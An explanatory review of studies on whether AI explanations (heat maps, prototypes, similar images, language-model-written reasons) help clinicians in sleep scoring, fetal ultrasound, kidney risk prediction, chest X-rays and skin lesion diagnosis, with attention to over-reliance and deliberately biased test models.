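| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| From the start, opaque | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 min |

Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 30% when the AI's help came after manual scoring. That figure compares the two ratios, 0.90 and 0.69. The scorers' own F1 was only 13% higher with the transparent version (0.59 against 0.52), and when help came from the start, their F1 was slightly lower with that version.

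The researchers divided by the AI's score because each condition used a different patient's recording, and the AI did better on some recordings than on others. This correction is fair if the recordings that are hard for the AI are equally hard for people. But the scorers counted arousals about equally accurately on the two recordings they first marked without suggestions, while the AI's F1 was 0.66 on one and 0.75 on the other. The correction may therefore have made the transparent version look better than it was. With only one recording per condition, nobody can tell how much of any difference came from the display rather than the patient.

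It is also unclear what counts as a correct answer. The scorers' unaided marks agreed only slightly more than expected by chance. When Kraft and colleagues used a consensus of these marks and the hospital's as the standard, the average F1 was 0.57 both before and after the scorers saw the AI's suggestions. With the suggestions, scorers found more of the consensus arousals (84%, up from about two-thirds) but also added many false ones. This result, which pools the two versions of the display, suggests that the AI mainly moved scorers towards the habits of the hospital whose data it had learned from. That is useful to a clinic that wants consistent scoring, but it is not the same as catching the AI's mistakes.

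Scoring with the transparent version took about twice as long, partly because the study required scorers to engage with the explanations. The scorers sped up once they knew the format.

### What the scorers' trust rested on

On a scale of 1 to 10, the scorers rated their trust in the transparent AI at 8.8 and in the opaque one at 7.3. They rated their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. Similarly, most clinicians told Darla and colleagues that they expected to trust AI more if they understood it, while only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights.

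There are two reasons to discount the ratings, however. The scorers gave them at the end of the study, when they had used both versions and could easily guess which one the researchers hoped they would prefer. Many of the experts Kraft and colleagues first approached refused to take part, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI or giving away their expertise, so the eight who agreed were probably friendlier to AI than their profession as a whole.

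The explanations also gave reason for caution. According to the bar chart, the model relied most on the pulse and the belts that measure breathing, whereas scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. Some scorers noticed this discrepancy. One remarked that the AI used very different data than a human scorer does, and another wanted it to prioritize the brain waves.

But the chart itself may have been partly wrong. The explanation method compares the model's response to the recording with its response to random noise and attributes the difference to individual data points. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that noise is a poor substitute for some signals and may distort the result. All eight scorers still called the explanations completely understandable and rated their plausibility at 8.5 out of 10. A scorer can judge whether a reason sounds sensible but can't tell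 from the screen whether it was the model's actual reason.

One scorer praised the AI for marking 95% of arousals correctly. On the two recordings with a consensus standard, it did find 73 of the 76 arousals, but 137 of its 210 marks were false. After reviewing the AI's suggestions, this scorer found 75 of the 76 arousals but made 236 false marks, compared with 156 false marks when working alone. Kraft and colleagues call this misplaced trust, and it did not depend on explanations. When given the opaque version from the start, the same scorer looked only at the suggested arousals and finished in five minutes. The AI happened to perform well on that recording, and the scorer's count was better than any other scorer's.

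### How a model estimates fetal age from typical images

Sonographers normally work out the age of a fetus by measuring parts of its body, such as the head, and comparing the result with a growth chart. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age by eye from 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head. They did this first alone, then with an AI model's prediction, and then with the prediction and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds.

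The model classifies a scan by comparing parts of it with *prototypes*, small regions of images from its training data. A neural network calculates how similar each prototype is to some part of the new scan. Each prototype has weights for different age ranges, each about two weeks wide. The model multiplies similarity by weight, adds up the results for each range, and picks the range with the highest total.

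Suppose a scan has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype and 0.5 to another. The first prototype has a weight of 2 for 30–32 weeks and 1 for 28–30 weeks, and the second has the reverse. The total for 30–32 weeks is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3, and for 28–30 weeks it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the model predicts 30–32 weeks.

The explanation displayed the matching regions with boxes and heat maps, and the instructions summed it up as "this looks like that". The full model had 65 prototypes, too many to show. The researchers therefore removed the small weights, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before. (Some skin-lesion tools use a looser form of the idea and display whole similar images.)

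Unlike the sleep explanations, these comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the answer, so they largely avoid Rudin's objection that an explanation is often a second model imitating the first. They can still be hard to follow, because two regions the network scores as similar may not look alike to a person. One participant complained that the boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another could not understand why some examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy.

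### Ten responses to the same explanations

| | Average error | Estimates within the model's range | Appropriate reliance | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23.5 days | 35% | – | 3.18 |
| With predictions | 15.7 days | 70% | 65.8% | 3.33 |
| With predictions and explanations | 14.3 days | 73% | 69.2% | 3.39 |

The predictions helped a great deal, though participants would have done better by copying the model, whose average error was 9.4 days. Adding explanations reduced the error by only another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the ten individual changes that Nicolson and colleagues published, runs from a reduction of about 4.5 days to an increase of about 1.7. The study is therefore too small to show whether explanations have a useful average benefit.

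The fetal scan study avoids the main weakness of the sleep study because participants saw the same predictions with and without explanations. However, they all went through the stages in the same order, so any gain in the last stage may have come from practice.

Nicolson and colleagues needed a new definition of appropriate reliance because an estimate in days is not simply right or wrong. They ask whether the model was closer to the true age than the participant's first estimate, and whether the participant then moved towards the model's estimate. Reliance is appropriate if both are true or neither is. Moving towards a worse estimate is over-reliance, and failing to move towards a better one is under-reliance. If the true age is 200 days, a sonographer first estimates 180 and the model estimates 195, she relies appropriately by moving to 185 and under-relies by staying at 180.

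The definition is based on whether the participant moves towards the model's estimate, not on whether the final answer is accurate. Suppose the true age is 200, and the sonographer had estimated 190 and the model 215. The model is further from the truth, so moving towards its estimate counts as over-reliance, even if she settles on 200. The measure can also reward blind copying, since someone who always follows the model is counted as relying on it appropriately whenever it is the more accurate of the two. By this measure, explanations made no significant difference. Even with explanations, participants failed to follow a better estimate more often than they followed a worse one.

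Participants responded very differently, which the averages don't show. One participant, who said that seeing where the model was looking improved their trust, went from agreeing with it on 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's error fell by the same amount, but their agreement rose only from 29% to 37%, so most of that improvement probably came from their own reading of the scans. Two participants agreed with the model on every image both times, so the explanations could have changed little for them. One of these two said they needed no explanation beyond proof that the model was accurate.

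A fourth response is the most worrying for designers, because it suggests that an explanation that makes no sense to a clinician can put them off advice that would have helped. This participant had agreed with the model on 97% of images before seeing explanations, but said that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped opening the predictions. Agreement fell to 69% and the error rose by 4.4 days, although the model's predictions had not changed.

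The error fell for six participants and rose for four. Age, experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit. Participants who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved, with a correlation of 0.74. That is encouraging, but Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research on prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much it influenced their decisions.

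Explanations did not raise trust here. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5, a difference that chance could explain. Over the whole study, participants also became less comfortable with the idea of using such tools in their own practice (from 4.3 to 3.5). Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match how sonographers think, because sonographers normally reason from measurements and landmarks, and none of the participants had used heat maps before.

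### AICare: reasons that clinicians can check against the record

If unfamiliar reasons are the problem, a display built around the patient's own record might work better. Zhu, Sui and colleagues tested one with 16 clinicians at Chinese hospitals, 13 in nephrology and three in obstetrics (*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 2026). Their tool, AICare, predicts dialysis patients' risk of death within a year and the risk of premature birth for women expecting more than one baby.

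The system draws the risk as a curve over the patient's visits, next to a list of measurements ranked by their weight in the prediction. A doctor who clicks on albumin, a blood protein, can see whether the risk rose as albumin fell. A language model writes a short summary and advice, and another page compares the patient with others.

Such a display lets clinicians check the data behind a prediction. Among the 12 clinicians whose screen recordings the researchers could use, senior clinicians did this more than junior ones. One chief physician objected that the written summary named digestive disease as a factor when the record showed a zero for it. She was right to reject the claim, but the summary may have introduced an error that was not in the risk estimate.

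Clinicians also judged the model's reasons against medical knowledge. One doctor said the model "opened up my thinking" by giving weight to sodium and a hormone that she did not usually consider. Another dismissed its emphasis on a kidney marker as contrary to what doctors know. Neither reaction shows whether the model was right about those patients.

Each clinician assessed five patients with AICare and five from a static record without AI. Accuracy figures are available only for eight clinicians at one hospital, who judged 29 of 40 cases correctly with AICare (72.5%) and 25 of 40 without it (62.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = .619). Average confidence across all 16 clinicians rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 with AICare (p = .018). They also reported less mental workload, and the time per case hardly changed.

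These results cannot isolate the effect of transparency because the comparison was with no AI at all. The clinicians who used AICare gained a prediction, an explanation and a set of graphs together. The graphs alone might have made them more confident, since several found trends much easier to read as curves than in tables. Zhu and colleagues attribute the increase to clinicians being able to verify the AI's evidence. The interviews make this plausible, but a fair test would compare AICare with a version that showed the same graphs and risk score without the reasons.

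### Confidence that rises without accuracy

In the fetal-age study, confidence also rose significantly when participants saw explanations, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale, again without a significant gain in accuracy. Whether this is good depends on which judgements people became more confident about. Suppose a doctor assesses ten patients, gets five right, and her average confidence rises from 3 to 4. She could reach that average by rating every case 4, which would make her just as confident when she is wrong as when she is right. She could also reach it by rating the five correct cases 5 and the others 3, which would give her a much better idea of which cases to discuss with a colleague.

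Nicolson and colleagues see a hint that some participants used the explanations to sort their estimates into doubtful and safe. Those who found the explanations helpful gave fewer middling ratings and more 2s and 4s. But the published ratings do not show whether the 4s went to the more accurate estimates. Zhu and colleagues collected a confidence rating for every case, so they could compare the ratings for correct and incorrect judgements, but the result they report is an average over all cases.

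Without that comparison, higher confidence is better treated as a warning than a benefit. A confident doctor is less likely to order another test or ask for a second opinion. That saves time if she is right, but it makes a mistake less likely to be caught. Strong and colleagues found that clinicians sometimes relied too much on the AI when its explanations seemed highly reassuring to them or when they were short of time.

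Junior clinicians' confidence rose from 3.00 to 3.69 when they used AICare, a larger increase than among their seniors. But the three juniors whose accuracy the researchers measured got 9 of 15 cases right with AICare, compared with 11 of 15 without it. A difference of two cases among three people proves nothing about junior clinicians in general, but a hospital that measured only its staff's confidence would have judged the tool a success with this group.

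## Chest X-rays: whether heat maps reveal a faulty model

A heat map is meant to point a clinician to the relevant area of an image and to expose a faulty model. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes heat maps as a way to check whether a tool is using relevant or irrelevant parts of an image. When researchers tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, a faulty model lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and heat maps that plainly marked the wrong place restored only about a fifth of the loss.

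### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Heat maps are supposed to expose *shortcuts*, patterns that predict the disease in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease itself. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* gives an example from Zech and colleagues, whose pneumonia model learned to recognise X-rays from an emergency-room device because pneumonia was much more common among the patients imaged there. In *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, one of the researchers explains that they had pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. The model could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, which improved its predictions on the pooled data but not at a new hospital system.

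A shortcut can make a useless model look good. Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 300 have pneumonia at the first but only 10 at the second. A model that recognises only the hospital gives every patient at the first the same high score and every patient at the second the same low one. Its AUROC is about 0.78 on the pooled patients but 0.5 within either hospital, which is no better than guessing.

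### How a heat map is computed

A neural network is a long mathematical function that turns the pixel values of an X-ray into a score for, say, pneumonia. The simplest way to explain the score, according to *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, uses the function's gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The software obtains the gradient by backpropagation, a calculation that works backwards through the network from the score. Maps of single pixels tend to look speckled, so many medical tools use Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works with larger regions:

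1. The software runs the X-ray through the network. The later layers produce *feature maps*, coarse grids with high values wherever the network has detected a particular pattern, such as a sharp edge or a hazy patch.
2. For each feature map, the software calculates how much the pneumonia score would change if each value in the grid rose slightly, and averages the results. This average is the feature map's weight.
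3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results together, square by square.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with four squares. The first has the values 0, 0, 0 and 3 and a weight of 0.5. The second has the values 2, 1, 0 and 1 and a weight of −0.2, because its pattern counts against pneumonia. Multiplying each value by its map's weight and adding the results for each square gives totals of −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 1.3. Only the fourth square gets any colour, because only its total is positive.

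A radiologist who sees that square can tell that something there raised the score, but not what. The square would look the same whether the first feature map detects fluid in the lung or the edge of an electrode on the patient's chest. She also can't see that the first two squares contained evidence against pneumonia, because the software has set them to zero. The calculation doesn't use the patient's true diagnosis, so a wrong prediction can produce as bright a map as a right one.

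Heat maps also located disease poorly when researchers tested them on chest X-rays. The Decoder reports one suspected cause, which is that the software stretches a grid of 14 by 14 squares over an X-ray of typically 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. On an X-ray 40 cm wide, each square covers nearly 3 cm, more than the width of many nodules that radiologists look for. The stretched map looks smooth, so clinicians can't see how coarse the original grid was.

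### Hospital clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a faulty model. The participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states.

According to The Hospitalist, each participant assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways), and more than one could apply. They assessed two patients without AI, six with AI predictions and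 one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

Of the six patients with AI predictions, three had predictions from a standard model with reasonable accuracy and three from a model with a planted bias. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registration entry, describes three biased models. One always gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Another always gave patients with a body mass index of 30 or more a high likelihood of heart failure. The third always gave a high likelihood of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

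The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* includes a heat map from the age-biased model, which the researchers had trained to estimate age but presented as a pneumonia detector. The map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, where low bone density is a sign of age. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so the highlighted bones should have been a clear warning. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it.

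| | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they used the biased model, and adding heat maps recovered 2.2 of those points. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that this recovery was not statistically significant. Clinicians would have been about nine points more accurate without the model and its maps.

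Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. A model that predicts the same disease for everyone in a group would be expected to cause this error. If the accuracy figures cover all three diagnoses, as their published definition suggests, clinicians' accuracy probably fell by much more than 11 points on the one diagnosis for which the model was biased.

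Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had thought the maps were obvious and expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. They probably failed to notice partly because two-thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. A clinician who does not know that a model can detect age on an X-ray may think a map that colours the collar bones is just badly drawn. To reject the prediction, she has to infer from where the colours are that the model is measuring something other than pneumonia.

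The filter behind the COPD bias would be even harder to expose with a heat map. The filter affects the whole X-ray, so a map might mark an odd area where the effect was strong, but no area represents the filter itself.

The experiment may overstate the problem. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, but someone who used the model for months might notice that it flagged every patient over 80. The participants were also clinicians who decide on treatment, and according to The Hospitalist, other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. Radiologists are an obvious example. The experiment may also understate the problem, because participants filled in an online survey without patients waiting. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera and colleagues at Yale expected time pressure to make such errors worse.

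### Marked regions and typical examples

Instead of a heat map, a tool can draw a box around the suspicious region or show a typical example of the disease. In a 2024 study in *Radiology*, Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues compared the two. They recruited 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, most of them still in specialist training. Each read eight chest X-rays and, after looking at each one, saw advice from a supposed AI called ChestAId. They could accept, edit or reject the advice.

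The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. One randomly chosen group saw boxes around the regions said to have influenced the advice. The other group saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Each piece of advice also came with a confidence level, which the researchers picked at random between 65% and 94%.

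| | Marked region | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Marked regions clearly helped doctors use correct advice. When the advice was wrong, doctors did 2.5 points worse with marked regions, but that difference could easily be due to chance, since they received wrong advice in only 429 readings. Neither kind of explanation protected doctors well against wrong advice, and they spent hardly any longer on it than on correct advice.

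On these averages, marked regions would lead to more correct diagnoses overall with any AI that was right more than a quarter of the time. Even if their true disadvantage with wrong advice were 10 points, they would still help overall with an AI that was right 60% of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but a missed collapsed lung is worse than a missed rib fracture.

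The researchers also measured how quickly doctors' final diagnoses aligned with the advice or diverged from it. They call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification, although it describes behaviour rather than an attitude. Doctors who saw marked regions aligned with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Yet the type of explanation did not significantly affect doctors' confidence in the diagnosis or how useful they found the advice.

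Some of the benefit probably came from showing doctors where to look. When the AI correctly reported a rib fracture, 64% of doctors who saw a marked region gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those who saw a typical example. Rib fractures are easy to overlook, and an image of another patient's fracture does not help doctors find this one. For a collapsed right lung, 97% of doctors in both groups were correct.

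The stated confidence affected radiologists and other doctors differently. When the advice was right, radiologists did better with marked regions than with examples only if the stated confidence was low, and other doctors only if it was high. Prinster and colleagues suggest that marked regions shown with high confidence sway non-radiologists particularly strongly, and that radiologists are particularly sceptical of examples shown with low confidence. The confidence figure was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so relying on it could not help anyone in this experiment.

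Three radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI. The boxes may therefore have been tidier than a real model's output, and they could not reveal a shortcut because no model was involved. No group saw the advice without an explanation.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* compares radiologists who saw a real model's heat maps with radiologists who did not. They looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% without, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Specificity, calculated from these figures, was about 77% with heat maps and 68% without.

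This is good evidence that heat maps can help, and it does not conflict with the Michigan result. When a heat map highlights a supposed lesion, a radiologist can look at that spot and recognise that it is a rib or a blood vessel. She knows how to check a claim about a patient's lungs. The Michigan participants had to judge the model, which few clinicians have training or practice in doing.

### The "false hope" argument and its critics

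In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods of explaining a model's output cannot justify a decision about a single patient. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia and its heat map highlights a cloudy patch in the right lung. The doctor knows that pneumonia causes such patches and assumes that the model detected one. But the model may have responded to a tube that crosses the patch, or to a texture left by the X-ray machine. The map would still seem to confirm the doctor's own reasoning. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing a model's performance thoroughly, both where it was developed and elsewhere, as a more direct way to make it safe.

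Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* in the same year. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call the result "ersatz understanding," meaning that people believe they understand a black box better when they have learned little about its logic. A doctor with ersatz understanding is arguably worse off than one who knows she doesn't understand the model, because the first doctor has less reason to check.

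One reply is that explanations can be useful without justifying a decision. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that heat maps may help physicians by showing which areas the AI focused on, and the radiologists who searched for lung lesions did raise fewer false alarms with them. This average gain doesn't refute Ghassemi and colleagues, since a doctor still can't cite the map as grounds for treating a particular patient. But it counts against removing heat maps from the screen solely because they can't justify individual treatment decisions.

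Another reply is that a single map is ambiguous, but developers can examine thousands. If the colour falls on the same corner of the image in most of them, something other than disease is probably driving the predictions. Performance tests can miss such a fault if nobody thinks of the right comparison. Testing the age-biased model on patients over 80 would have exposed the bias at once, because the model predicted pneumonia for all of them and so had a specificity of zero in that group. But few hospitals would think to compare filtered with unfiltered X-rays. Heat maps and performance tests therefore catch different faults, and both work best before a tool reaches the ward.

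Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and call for the field to change direction. Their position paper, co-authored by Ghassemi and many others, criticises explanations that developers add to a finished black box to win users' trust. They accept that such methods can help with debugging, and their criticism does not cover models that people can understand directly. Their main argument is that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. Any other explanation, they say, is either unfaithful or not known to be faithful.

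The dilemma is too strict, because an explanation can be accurate but incomplete. A gradient is an exact property of the network, but a heat map leaves too much out. A partial explanation could still be valuable if it covered what a clinician needs. In a sense, the age-biased model's map did this by marking bones, yet clinicians still followed the model. That result supports Afroogh and colleagues' practical conclusion better than their dilemma does.

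They propose that qualified experts systematically check a model's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. Like Duke's local tests of Sepsis Watch, these checks would show how far to trust a model overall, but not whether a particular prediction is right.

### Explanations and clinicians' trust

One argument for explanations is that they make clinicians trust AI. For their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten studies that measured this effect on practising clinicians. In five of the studies, explanations increased trust, and in three they had no significant effect. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how complex and coherent they were.

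Seven of the ten studies used medical images, and four of these found a positive association between explanations and trust, but the studies' methods make this evidence weaker than it looks. One asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether explanations would make them trust and use AI. In another, pathologists used a tool that highlighted the areas behind its predictions, and 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, while about 10% disagreed. A third used 13 radiologists' confidence as a proxy for trust and found no effect. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in every study.

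Like Strong and colleagues, the review warns that more trust is not always better. An explanation that raises trust in a good model and a biased one alike would count as a success in most of the studies it covers. The review's search ended in March 2023, before the Michigan team and Prinster's team published experiments that included deliberately wrong predictions.

### Whether newer image explanations do better

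Later reviews still find that explanations add little beyond the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The heat map came from SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to several copies of an image and averages their gradient maps. This reduces the speckle, but the map still shows only where the model was sensitive.

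*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* notes concerns about whether Grad-CAM and similar methods are faithful and stable, and says that they often fail to convey how uncertain the explanation is. A review of AI for oesophageal cancer, *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, recommends comparing heat maps with areas that experts have marked and checking that the maps stay stable when the image changes slightly. Developers can do both without involving clinicians, and neither check would show that clinicians can interpret the maps.

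For a *counterfactual* explanation, the software instead alters the image until the model changes its answer, so the user sees what would have to be different. For the age-biased model, the altered X-ray might show the same lungs but denser bones, which would be a more direct clue than colour on the collar bones. Another of the eight stronger studies randomly assigned 118 people to counterfactuals or one of two kinds of heat map. Those with counterfactuals understood the model better, trusted it more and were more satisfied. The participants were not medical experts, and a clinician might judge the altered images differently.

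In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, researchers interviewed radiologists about three kinds of explanation for a model that estimates how far a cancer has spread. The first let them verify individual lesions, which exposed local errors but not how the model reached its estimate. The second was an abstract visualisation that they found hard to interpret, and when it revealed errors in the model's overall decisions, they became less confident in the AI. They trusted the third most because it resembled their own clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to use.

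## Skin lesions: one model's prediction displayed in several ways

An AI that classifies photographs of skin can present its answer as a percentage, a heat map, a set of similar pictures or a few written reasons. A study of 1,096 people kept the model the same and changed only the display, to measure how the display affected people's judgement. Written reasons made lay people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Physicians seemed to resist its mistakes, but they got so few diagnoses right on their own that wrong advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy.

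### From three displays to four

Philipp Tschandl and colleagues varied how an AI model's predictions were displayed in their 2020 study *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*. According to the review *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, they trained one neural network on 8,012 images and presented its output as a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or images of similar lesions.

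Each display leaves out something different. Suppose the network gives a lesion a 50% chance of being a harmless mole, a 30% chance of being melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) and a 20% chance of being basal cell carcinoma (a cancer that rarely spreads). The single figure for malignancy would be 50%. It would also be 50% for a lesion with an even chance of being melanoma or a harmless mole, although a doctor might consider that lesion more urgent. The display of similar images leaves out the numbers.

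*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a 2025 preprint by Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Tschandl, compared four displays. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title. DHInsights' report on the journal version, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), gives the same main figures as the preprint.

- The plain display gave the predicted diagnosis and the model's confidence in it.
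- The heat map came from Grad-CAM, as in many medical imaging tools.
- The similar-images display showed three training images with the same diagnosis as the prediction. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the software picked the images whose lists were closest to the new one.
- The written reasons were short bullet points from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both images and text.

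The researchers sent GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to list the reasons for that diagnosis and write nothing else. These instructions did not allow it to disagree. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, so its text gave reasons for the prediction without showing how the classifier had reached it.

The other two explanations were one-sided as well. The similar images all had the predicted diagnosis, and Grad-CAM discards evidence against the prediction. Users could see that a prediction was uncertain only from the confidence figure.

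Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one display and one order. In the human-first groups, participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's output and could change it. In the AI-first groups, they saw the output with the photograph, answered, then reconsidered their answer with the output hidden. The gains and losses below compare answers before and after AI advice, so they come from the human-first groups.

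### Lay people's gains and losses

Lay people's use of such tools also affects clinicians. A third of adults turn to AI for health information, according to *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026). When a patient arrives convinced of a wrong answer, the doctor also has to talk them out of it.

The 623 lay people in the study first had a short lesson on the signs of melanoma. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 and wrong on 2 for everyone. Participants got 69.7% right on their own and 75.8% with the AI.

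| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped people more when the AI was right also harmed them more when it was wrong. None of the explanations helped people tell whether the AI was right. Written reasons had the best overall result only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

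The gap between the gain and the loss was 34.5 points with written reasons and 23.2 points with the plain prediction, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant on its own.

The overall improvement came almost entirely from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. The AI therefore helped lay people mistake fewer harmless moles for cancer, but did not clearly help them recognise cancer.

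In one example of how the written reasons misled people, the classifier labeled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V generated the supporting reason "The shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader who checked this against the photograph could find it true, because the mole was irregular. But irregular moles are often harmless, and lay people have seen too few moles to know how much irregularity to expect. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V's reasons rarely included invented signs and more often included signs that were only partly present or hard to make out.

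Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative the heat maps, similar images and written reasons were. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, lay people gained about 11 points more from written reasons than from heat maps, and about 9 points more than from similar images. When the explanations were good, written reasons had no clear advantage. This suggests that fluent wording persuaded people even when the content was weak.

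### How accurate the AI has to be

Based on estimates from the figures in the table, such a tool would do lay people more good than harm if the AI is right more than about 61% of the time with written reasons, or about 63% of the time with the plain prediction. Written reasons are better than the plain prediction if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

Some skin classifiers fall below these levels. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) describes a comparison on 1,117 cases. An early neural network was right on 56.7% of them, and a newer foundation model, a large general model adapted to the task, was right on 72.2%. If lay people responded to these models as they did in Xu's experiment, the early network would make them slightly less accurate with either display. The newer model would make them about four points more accurate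 with written reasons and about two with the plain prediction. These estimates are rough because the comparison involved more than two possible diagnoses. They also give equal weight to a missed melanoma and a false alarm.

The researchers used a 2024 version of GPT-4V. A newer language model might write more careful reasons but still miss the classifier's errors. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026), a dermatologist, gave 200 lesions to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and each diagnosed about 42% correctly. A neural network design from 2015, retrained on skin images, got 62%. Doctors had found all these lesions worrying enough to biopsy, so they were harder to diagnose than most moles. The result is still a reason for developers to have a specialised classifier make the diagnosis and a language model explain it, as Xu and colleagues did.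 However, the language model would then sometimes give reasons for a wrong diagnosis because it could not detect the error.

### Physicians and the plain prediction

The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, with autocomplete drawing on a list of 445 skin diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions: eczema, pityriasis rosea (a rash that usually clears up by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a rare cancer). The physicians had no patient history and could not examine the patients. Without AI help, they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time and included it anywhere in their answers 16.1% of the time.

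| Display | Gain, correct diagnosis listed first | Gain, correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prediction | 25.8 points | 45.0 points |
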